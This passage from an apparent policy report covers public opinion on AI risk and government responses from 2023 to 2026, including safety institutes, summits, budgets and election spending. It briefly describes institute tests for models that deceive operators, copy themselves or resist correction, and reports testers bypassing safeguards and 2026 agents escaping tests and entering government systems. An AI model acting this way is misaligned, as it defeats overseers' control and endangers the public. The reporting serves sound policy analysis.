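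One researcher who shared the concern, but thought it most likely that AI capable of causing extinction was still more than ten years away, warned in 2023 that the campaign might have succeeded too soon. The researcher argued that experts and politicians had staked their reputations on the danger, and that if AI had brought only useful products and some ordinary harms by 2028, the public might remember a false alarm just as the real danger approached. Others replied that AI would go on impressing people, so nobody would feel misled. A third view was that people would enjoy the benefits and stop believing in the risk. In American polls, concern about extinction dipped in late 2024, as the pessimists would have predicted, but it had recovered by 2026, which suggests that the public has not dismissed the 2023 warnings as a false alarm.

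### Jobs, deepfakes and children

Extinction is not the main thing people fear from AI. In the survey of spring 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about a series of possible results. Respondents were "very concerned" about these in the following proportions:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% |
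| Political propaganda | 56% |
| Loss of privacy | 54% |
| Fewer face-to-face social interactions | 47% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% |
| Worse mental health problems | 43% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 37% |
| The end of the human race | 18% |

The last row comes from a separate question in the same survey, but the gap is too wide for the layout to explain. Older fears of extinction also still rank above AI. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave Americans much the same list it had given Britons, and 16% put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid.

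Loss of human oversight, which came second in the table, is the one public concern that overlaps with those of AI safety researchers. It is close to what they mean by losing control of AI, but respondents may have had something more ordinary in mind, such as being turned down by a computer for a loan or a job interview.

Fear for jobs is old, as the unchanged Monmouth figures show, but it has recently grown again. McClain and Park report that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. On a similar question, Quinnipiac University (2026) found a rise from 56% to 70% in less than a year. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) reports that seven in ten people in Britain are worried about AI's economic effects and one in five expects civil unrest.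 Most of the growth in concern came two or three years after ChatGPT's launch, so it more likely reflects newer systems and news about employers than the surprise of late 2022.

Many people also worry about children and human relationships. When YouGov asked Americans about technology in general, 79% were concerned about its effects on children's development, and 41% were concerned that some technology might end the human race. In the August 2025 survey, 45% said AI had already had a negative effect on the youngest generations, while 26% saw a positive one, and 40% saw a negative effect on dating and romance. Chat assistants are a more direct cause of concern about children and relationships, since people confide in them and students write essays with them. Adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots, are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as that they help it.

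Young adults' views seem to support Critch's idea that people learn about the danger by using a fallible product, but the wider figures do not. In June 2025 YouGov found that 51% of Americans who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one, whereas 47% of all Americans expected a negative effect. People who like AI probably use it more, so the figures don't prove that use reassures anyone, but they give no sign that experience has made regular users more worried. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. That knowledge may come from reading the warnings as much as from using a chatbot.

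People who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI may still consider other issues more important. Britain's official statistics agency reports that the cost of living, the National Health Service and the economy have been the issues people most often call important since October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out (ONS, 2026). The share who call employment important rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. Fear of AI may account for some of this rise, but people worry about work for many reasons.

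Support for AI regulation is broad and probably shallow. In spring 2026, 75% of Americans told YouGov they wanted more regulation of AI (48% "much more" and 27% somewhat more). They were far less certain about an actual policy dispute, whether the federal government should stop states from passing their own AI laws: 40% were opposed, 31% were in favour and 30% were not sure. A politician who ignored the 75% would not obviously lose votes at the next election.

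### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics thought that the alarm of 2023 did damage by focusing on the wrong dangers. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, responded to the extinction-risk statement by saying that people should worry about the real harms companies do in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. The journal *Nature* argued in June 2023 that talk of AI destroying humanity suited the technology companies and hindered regulation of the harm AI was already doing. The underlying argument is that newspapers, legislators and foundations have limited time and money, so whatever they give to a speculative catastrophe they cannot give to biased software, surveillance or lost jobs.

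If that is right, anyone who argues that chat assistants helped AI safety has to subtract the neglected harms from the benefits of the alarm. But the argument holds only if the alarm drew attention away from other AI issues. It could have drawn attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or one worry about AI could have led people to others.

The AI-governance researcher mentioned above tested the charge in late 2023. President Biden's order on AI that October counted against it, because the order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. The researcher also found that critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring as before it.

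The most detailed test used Google searches from January 2022 onwards for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, Bender herself and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. General interest in AI could increase searches for both extinction and present harms, so the researcher used a statistical model to allow for it. For ten of the topics, the estimated effect of interest in extinction was indistinguishable from zero. For the other four, the model estimated that a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a topic's popularity normally varies) in interest in extinction increased searches for Bender by 0.4 standard deviations and for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, and reduced searches for copyright by 0.3 and for AI ethics by 0.1. Searches for 11 of the 14 topics, including copyright and AI ethics, still rose over the period.

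Funding followed a similar pattern. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after giving it $0.57 million over five years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

These data rule out a collapse of interest in present harms, but not a smaller decline. The model is valid only if nothing apart from general interest in AI affects both kinds of search. The researcher accepted that this was unrealistic and called the evidence weak. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so the 2023 figures may reflect decisions made before the alarm. The data also end within a year of ChatGPT's launch. A rising total cannot show how much higher it would have risen without the talk of extinction, which is the comparison the critics care about. The researcher, who openly leaned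 towards the extinction side, also conceded that one piece of evidence supported the critics. At the British government's AI summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers, although the organisers argued that other bodies were already handling everyday harms.

Later polls make it less likely that worry about extinction greatly distracted the public from AI's other harms. Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, while concern about extinction also rose. By 2026, Americans were more than three times as likely to be very concerned about deepfakes as about human extinction.

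This only partly supports the claim that chat assistants helped AI safety. The public alarm that lasted is mostly about jobs, deception and children, and a law on deepfakes does little to stop an AI system from helping someone build a weapon. Some remedies would address both kinds of harm. The Center for AI Safety pointed to legal liability for developers, which the AI Now Institute had proposed and which would cover anything from copyright infringement to the creation of chemical weapons. How much public alarm improves safety therefore depends on which remedies governments choose.

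## Safety institutes, summits and laws after 2023

In 2023 several governments that had talked about AI for years began to set up institutions to deal with it. Britain created a taskforce in the spring and turned it into the world's first AI safety institute in the autumn. The United States issued an executive order and announced its own institute, the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers, and the European Union agreed on a law that places duties on the makers of general-purpose models. All of this followed the release of ChatGPT, and the evidence that ChatGPT caused it is strong for Britain, where ministers said so in print, but weaker elsewhere.

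### From a British taskforce to a safety institute

In March 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chat assistants, and in April it promised the taskforce £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* used ChatGPT and Google Bard as its examples of the technology. In the trade press, UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce* presented the money as a response to growing awareness of such products and concern about them.

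At that stage the taskforce focused more on using AI than on preventing disasters. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities and to adopt the technology widely, citing research suggesting that it could triple national productivity growth. They planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots within six months. This was in addition to about £900 million for computing. Safety mattered partly as a way to get businesses and the public to trust AI and adopt it.

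Over the next six months, safety became the taskforce's main concern. In June ministers chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its chair. He had warned in the *Financial Times* that April about a race to build "God-like AI". The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, mentioned ChatGPT again, along with Bard and Claude, but ministers now wanted Hogarth to build British leadership in AI safety as well as development. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that Sunak had announced the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October. It opened a week later. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the institute took over the safety research and testing, while the technology department kept the work of finding uses for AI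 in public services and building up British capability.

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave the most direct testimony about what prompted the UK's AI Safety Institute. In her foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from her Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, she called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Ministers write forewords to persuade, and the comparison could also support the view that ChatGPT sped up AI development, since the Soviet satellite of 1957 frightened Americans into a race. Still, officials had already named ChatGPT in April, before they had a safety institute to justify.

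The popularity of chat assistants seems to have led ministers to spend money on AI, and expert warnings seem to have shifted that spending towards safety. The government announced the taskforce on 13 March 2023, one day before OpenAI released GPT-4 and nine days before the pause letter, so it was not reacting to either. ChatGPT and its early rivals could have prompted the announcement, but the taskforce was at first mainly about adoption. It turned towards safety after the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction-risk statement.

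### The Bletchley and Seoul summits

In June 2023, about a week after the extinction-risk statement, Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. He held it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and it opened with demonstrations by the taskforce. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI "poses significant risks", as the AI Safety Institute noted in a later progress report. The declaration did not commit them to any particular rule.

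Two other agreements were more practical. The countries commissioned a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI and its dangers, with Bengio leading the writing, a panel from the participating countries advising him, and the British institute acting as secretariat. DSIT limited the report to summarising existing research, without policy recommendations. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind were among those that promised to work with the institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

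At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the companies made more specific promises. Sixteen of them, including one from China, agreed to publish safety frameworks. Each would state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies set their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise them for exceeding one. Ten governments and the EU also agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Kraus (2025) reports in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Japan, Canada and South Korea were among the countries that said they would create safety institutes, and that the United States announced an international network of them in autumn 2024.

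Chat assistants are linked only indirectly to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. By June 2023, they had contributed to a new taskforce that Sunak could show other governments and a warning from leading researchers that he had to answer. The Bletchley summit then led to the Seoul summit.

### The American commitments, order and institute

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test new models before release with outside help, protect trained models from theft, and share information about risks. On 30 October President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on the largest models they trained and share their safety test results with the government.

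The duty to report began at 10^26 computing operations for most models, but at 10^23, a thousandth as many, for models trained on biological sequences such as DNA. The Center for AI Safety explained in a 2024 newsletter that this threshold was lower because smaller models of that kind could pose more acute risks. Two days after the order, the administration announced a safety institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

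Most of the evidence that ChatGPT caused these measures is timing. The White House called in the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic in May 2023, when those companies were competing to sell chat assistants, and the same four were among the seven that signed in July. NIST's work shows more clearly what changed. It had a framework for managing AI risks before ChatGPT, and the newsletter reported that it was revising its guidance to cover generative AI. When the White House asked Congress to fund the institute, it said the institute would put the older framework into practice, partly by testing models for dangerous capabilities. NIST and its framework would therefore have existed without chat assistants, but chat assistants gave NIST a new kind of system to deal with and probably created much of the political support for a separate institute.

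### The G7's Hiroshima process

Kraus traces the G7's record on AI back to 1982, when François Mitterrand, the French president, mentioned it in an address. AI was then almost absent from G7 documents until 2016. From 2017 ministers and leaders issued several statements, mostly about economic benefits but with some attention to bias, privacy, safety and misuse. In 2020 the G7 countries and several others founded the Global Partnership on AI, whose members pledged to respect principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted the year before. G7 leaders endorsed the partnership in 2021 and 2022, but AI was a minor topic at both summits.

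AI became a major topic for the G7 in 2023, when Japan held the chair. The leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process to study generative AI, and that October it produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. The code covers testing for biological threats and for models that could replicate themselves, as well as cybersecurity, safety research and respect for intellectual property. Kraus credits ChatGPT with "fueling" this work. The timing of the process supports that link, and so does its subject, because generative AI is the technology behind chat assistants.

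Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, said the code was "built heavily upon" the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House in July. Treating the commitments and the code as separate gains therefore counts much of the same content twice.

### The European rules on general-purpose models

The EU began drafting its AI Act before ChatGPT came out, so versions from before and after its release can be compared. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for a model that might serve thousands of uses. France then proposed extending the law to general-purpose models. Kraus dates France's proposal to about 18 months before late 2023, or spring 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT. On 6 December 2022 the member governments adopted a common position that covered such models.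 They can't have written it in response to ChatGPT, which had been out for only six days.

The EU's AI Act became more demanding after 2022. The European Parliament added duties for makers of foundation models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on two levels of duty that December. Every company that offers a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its maker must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The 2022 position had nothing like this second level. GPT-4 and the warnings of spring 2023 are a plausible reason for it, but the drafts don't include the reason for the change.

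The commercial success of chat assistants also created opposition to the rules. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves, although France had originally proposed covering those models. Kraus connects the reversal with Mistral, a French developer that had raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the cost of complying "could kill Mistral". A few months later Microsoft bought a minority stake in the company, and the Center for AI Safety reported that some people doubted whether Mistral had been sincere when it cited its small size. The rules survived, but the investment boom that followed ChatGPT had helped turn France against them.

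### What a safety institute can do

A safety institute is a team of government researchers who try to find out what an advanced model can do and how it might cause harm. Developers test their own models, but DSIT argued in the founding paper that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. It also said that only governments could run some national security tests, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge. A biologist at an AI company may not know which detail would matter most to someone making a weapon, and officials who do know cannot simply tell the company.

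DSIT gave the British institute four kinds of test to start with:

- Misuse: how much a model helps someone who wants to break into computers, make biological or chemical weapons, or spread disinformation.
- Social effects: whether it manipulates people, harms them psychologically or treats groups unfairly.
- Safeguards: whether people or automated programs can get past the protections that a developer has added, either in the whole system or one component at a time.
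- Loss of control: whether a model can deceive the people operating it, copy itself, resist correction or help to build stronger AI.

The institute can run these tests before release only if the developer gives it access to the model. In 2023 leading companies promised the taskforce "priority access", but DSIT said only that it would seek the same for the institute. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Companies entered all these arrangements voluntarily. The British institute reported in early 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment. In November 2024 it published a joint report with the American institute on an updated version of Claude. The institutes also share findings privately with developers and other governments, because a public account of how to defeat a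 safeguard could help an attacker.

Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model, fix a fault or postpone a launch. DSIT wrote that the British institute is "not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. The European Commission has much more power under the AI Act, since it can demand information from developers and fine them. In June 2026, a US House committee approved a bill to write the American institute into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Until then, the institute had depended on the executive branch for its existence. By this time it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute had become the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

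In November 2026, House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for 30 days, or 60 if the agency needed longer, and generally to follow its recommendations before release (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The bill gives this job to an intelligence agency rather than the American institute, which indicates how far the institute is from having compulsory powers. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security, by contrast, calls for agencies to design a voluntary scheme and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

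### Whether the tests have changed anything

Developers have sometimes acted on what the institutes found. In September 2025 OpenAI said that testers at the American centre had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the assistant that can operate a computer and visit websites for its user. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found a general method for getting past its safeguards, and that it had restructured the safeguards in response instead of just blocking that method.

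These are the companies' own accounts, and the companies have an interest in saying that their co-operation with government testers went well. But the accounts are specific about what the testers found and what the developer did next. Ministers have been vaguer. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, and that this had helped to identify risks in advance. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of the debate, does not specify the risks or what Anthropic changed.

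The examples show that government testers can find faults that a well-resourced developer has missed, which benefits safety. Some of these faults, such as those in ChatGPT Agent, matter mainly because chat assistants are popular. The work on bypassing safeguards should be more widely useful, because developers will need to protect much more capable systems against misuse. No developer in these examples abandoned or delayed a model because an institute objected.

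### Budgets

The British institute is far richer than the American one, as the press often reports, but the usual figures are easy to misread. Mint, an Indian financial newspaper, called it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models, citing £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The £66 million is the planned budget for 2025–26 alone. The £240 million came from the government's Spending Review of June 2025, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. It covers the following four years at £60 million each, a 9% cut from 2025–26 before inflation. DSIT (2025) later published the yearly allocations, and DSIT said the money would maintain the institute's current operations. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

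Official American figures are close to the usual $10 million a year. For fiscal year 2026 Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. "Up to" sets a maximum, although US House members (2026) described the same sum as an allocation when they asked for NIST's AI work to have priority in the next budget. NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the centre's funding slightly higher, at $11.0 million, and said the administration had requested $28.0 million for fiscal year 2027.

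| Institute | Period | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2025–26 | £66 million | Planned budget for one year |
| United Kingdom | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year | The £240 million settlement, spread over four years |
| United States | Fiscal year 2024 | $10 million | Money from Congress |
| United States | Fiscal year 2026 | $10–11 million | Congress's ceiling and NIST's own figure |
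| United States | Fiscal year 2027 | $28 million | The administration's request |

The American budget is about one-eighth of the British one, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*. The requested $28 million would still be only about a third of the British budget. The White House asked for $65 million in 2024, which would have brought the institute closer to the British scale, but Congress never funded it. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, AP reported.

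Both budgets are tiny compared with the industry's. The Center for AI Safety newsletter that reported the first $10 million also reported that Amazon had raised its investment in Anthropic to $4 billion, 400 times as much. An institute doesn't need to match AI companies' spending, because testing a model costs far less than building one, but it does have to compete with them for the same researchers.

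### What governments would probably have done anyway

The European rules are the most likely to have existed without chat assistants, because the member governments' 2022 text already covered general-purpose models. The EU would probably still have passed some duties for these models, perhaps with less dispute, but it is less likely to have added the extra duties for the most powerful ones. The G7 had issued statements of principles for years and would probably have issued another, but a detailed code for developers seems less likely without the American commitments that supplied much of it.

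The White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, which covered issues such as biased algorithms, privacy and the right to reach a human being. Biden might well have issued an order on those subjects even if chat assistants had not become popular. But to require reports on the largest models and set up an institute to test for dangerous capabilities, officials would have had to worry about general-purpose models before most voters had heard of one.

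Britain is the clearest case of a government that was concerned about AI risk before ChatGPT but had done little about it. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk from general AI that does not share human aims, but over the next 18 months it set up no body to test for that risk. A minister who wanted one would have had to explain the danger to colleagues who had never seen a computer hold a conversation. ChatGPT made the danger much easier to explain. Without chat assistants, there would probably have been no AI Safety Institute in 2023, no Bletchley summit and none of the meetings that followed from it.

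Chat assistants in general deserve that credit more than the hurried launch of November 2022 does. If the first assistant had come out with GPT-4, the British taskforce might have started in the summer instead of the spring, and the summit might have slipped into 2024. Elections made such delays more important, because Sunak lost office in July 2024, Biden left office in January 2025, and the next American president cancelled Biden's order on his first day. Both institutes would probably still have had time to open after a delay of a few months, but the American one might never have opened after a delay of a year and a half.

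Chat assistants drew ministers' attention to AI, but the Canadian and British governments put much more money into developing it than into testing it. Canada announced 50 million Canadian dollars for its safety institute alongside a 2 billion dollar fund to give researchers and companies more computing power. Britain also put far more into computing than into its taskforce, although DSIT promised the British safety institute priority access to some of the machines.

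## Whether government attention lasted

Many of the governments that worried about AI in 2023 turned to promoting it in 2025, then grew worried again in 2026 after a series of security incidents. The safety institutes survived both changes. Anyone who claims that chat assistants brought lasting gains for safety has to explain why concern faded in 2025 and show that its return in 2026 was partly due to the first wave of attention. Political scientists have studied such waves since the 1970s, and their work gives some idea of what to expect.

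### How long official attention usually lasts

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in a domestic problem follows a cycle that depends less on how bad the problem is than on people's alarm and later boredom. Experts notice the problem first. Then a crisis alarms the public, which is briefly enthusiastic about solving it. Enthusiasm fades as people learn how much they would have to give up to solve it, and the problem ends up in "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (Downs, quoted by the policy scholar Matthew Cahn).

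The political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments act during only a small part of such a cycle. In his account, people must be paying attention to a problem, somebody must have a workable solution, and politicians must have the motive and the opportunity to adopt it, all at the same time. He called this a window of opportunity. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close before anyone can use them because attention shifts before officials can design a policy from scratch, so somebody has to prepare the solution in advance. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon's advice that those who miss their chance must "bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

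Policy windows often open after what Kingdon called a focusing event, which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. Birkland (2018) considers this definition too broad, and most later research deals with events that are sudden, rare and harmful, such as earthquakes and industrial accidents. The launch of ChatGPT fits Kingdon's definition, since ministers could try the product themselves, but it fits the narrower one badly because it did little immediate harm. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that such events can mobilise interest groups, some of which try to contain the issue.

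Downs relied on his impressions of environmental politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea by counting how often the American federal government founded, replaced or abolished a government body from 1933 to mid-1982. It sorted the 2,071 cases by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak. The environment, for example, had no recorded activity before the 1960s, and 67% of its total came in the 1970s.

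In the five areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66% higher afterward. Much of the later activity replaced one body with another that had a similar job. In commerce, replacements made up 38% of the changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood argued that once a problem has its own agency, no one has to prove any longer that it is the government's business, and the agency's staff will defend the work. Their measure is crude, since a government can rename an office without changing what it does, and some of the increase may reflect the general growth of the federal government.

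Applied to AI, these theories predict that government interest would fall after 2023, that industry would organise against regulation, and that most of the new institutes would survive with different names and missions. They also predict that governments would be better prepared for a later scare than they were for ChatGPT.

### The retreat of 2025

The reversal began in January 2025, when President Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day in office. The following month France hosted the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits under the name AI Action Summit, though one commentator called it the "Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit". Kraus reports that it ended with investment pledges running to 12 figures. Vice-President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there, and the United States and Britain refused to sign a summit statement that discussed AI ethics.

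Soon afterwards, Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, although the government had promised in 2023 that the institute would study bias and misinformation. A few months later, the American institute also lost the word "safety" from its name and gained the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

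The change went well beyond the institutes. In June 2025, less than two years after the G7's code of conduct, its leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that did not contain the word "safety". The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act. The British government kept postponing its AI bill. The US Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal ones to replace them, and Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who had signed his state's AI law a year earlier, supported a moratorium.

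Americans were about as concerned about AI in June 2025 as they had been in the summer of 2023, so Downs's explanation, public boredom, does not account for governments' retreat. Politicians instead lost their motive to act, which is the part of Kingdon's theory that an election can change suddenly.

Trump's election can't be the only cause. Kraus points out that France began planning its summit, and questioning Europe's liability rules, well before Trump won. Other causes were competition with China, the military uses of AI, and lobbying by companies that could now point to large revenues (OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion a year by mid-2025). American searches for "AI race" had risen significantly after ChatGPT came out. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a prominent Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Donelan had made the same comparison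 about ChatGPT in 2023 to introduce a safety institute, but in 2025 it was used to argue for faster development.

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Safe and trusted AI was one of its seven themes, which also included economic development and wider access to computing. In a little over two years, the series had gone from a meeting about the dangers of advanced AI to a general conference on the technology.

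Some work continued with less public attention. Several institutes tested models together, and Bengio's scientific report, which the Bletchley countries had commissioned, continued to be published. American states also kept legislating. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it took effect in January 2026, as Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The law shows that it was mainly national governments that retreated, and it helps explain why the industry wanted Congress to override the states.

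### The money on both sides

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (organisations that raise and spend money on American elections). They copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward those who opposed it. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million, and that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

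A rival network, Public First, followed within months. Its supporters want stricter regulation, and its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to an associated non-profit, on condition that the non-profit did not spend the money on elections. The table gives the two networks' results in the November 2026 elections, taken from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

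| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan district. His race took more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million that Sledge found the networks had spent on primaries. Bores lost in June. The attack on him also cost the network donations. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not donate again.

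After the primaries the networks cut their spending sharply. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which Sledge's interviewees attributed to the public's growing dislike of AI. Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost in strongly Republican South Carolina. It also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won Florida's governorship and came out in favour of state AI regulation anyway.

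The central dispute between such groups is whether Congress should set a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Opponents of regulation have an advantage because they can win by blocking a bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, so they would need at least four Republicans to pass a safety law, and the president could still veto it.

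The commercial success of chat assistants helped fund both sides. Anthropic earns its money by selling Claude, and the side it supports spent more on these elections than its opponents did. Among the opponents of regulation, Brockman owes much of his political influence to OpenAI's success, but Andreessen and Horowitz were rich long before ChatGPT. Commercial success also gave these opponents the argument that regulation would endanger a valuable industry. That argument had already changed France's position in 2023, before any of these committees existed.

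### The return of attention in 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, repeatedly reached computer systems outside the environments where developers were testing or training them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists agents that broke out of tests, bypassed safeguards and got into government systems. AFP reported that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 22 October because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

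The British government responded on 24 October, four days before the Budget, by announcing another £120 million for the AI Security Institute. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), it also promised £130 million for two programmes to defend computer networks and £165 million for protection against biological threats, including £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect them. If the institute spends the £120 million over the three full years left in its current settlement, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

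The package had also shifted towards security since 2023, when ministers intended the first £100 million mainly for adopting AI. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by techUK, an association of British technology companies, counts at least £415 million for security out of a little over £700 million. techUK had asked for a bigger budget for the institute, so at least part of the industry no longer saw government testing as a threat. But much of the security money will pay for defence against hackers and disease rather than for research on controlling AI.

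The Trump administration also acted, but avoided binding requirements. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but Tam describes it as part of a voluntary, industry-led approach. Federal bills that would require audits, incident reports or a way to shut down dangerous systems had not become law by late November. States went further, with New York's law taking effect in January 2027 and Illinois requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

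Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also agreed in September to a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent announced an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

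Part of this restored earlier efforts that had lapsed. Biden and Xi had already agreed to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons, and their officials had held talks in Geneva. Trump still opposed international rules. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the technology had "some bad elements", but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

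The November elections made legislation more likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a bill on advanced AI so that it would override only weaker state laws. The bill would also require audits when developers use AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement.

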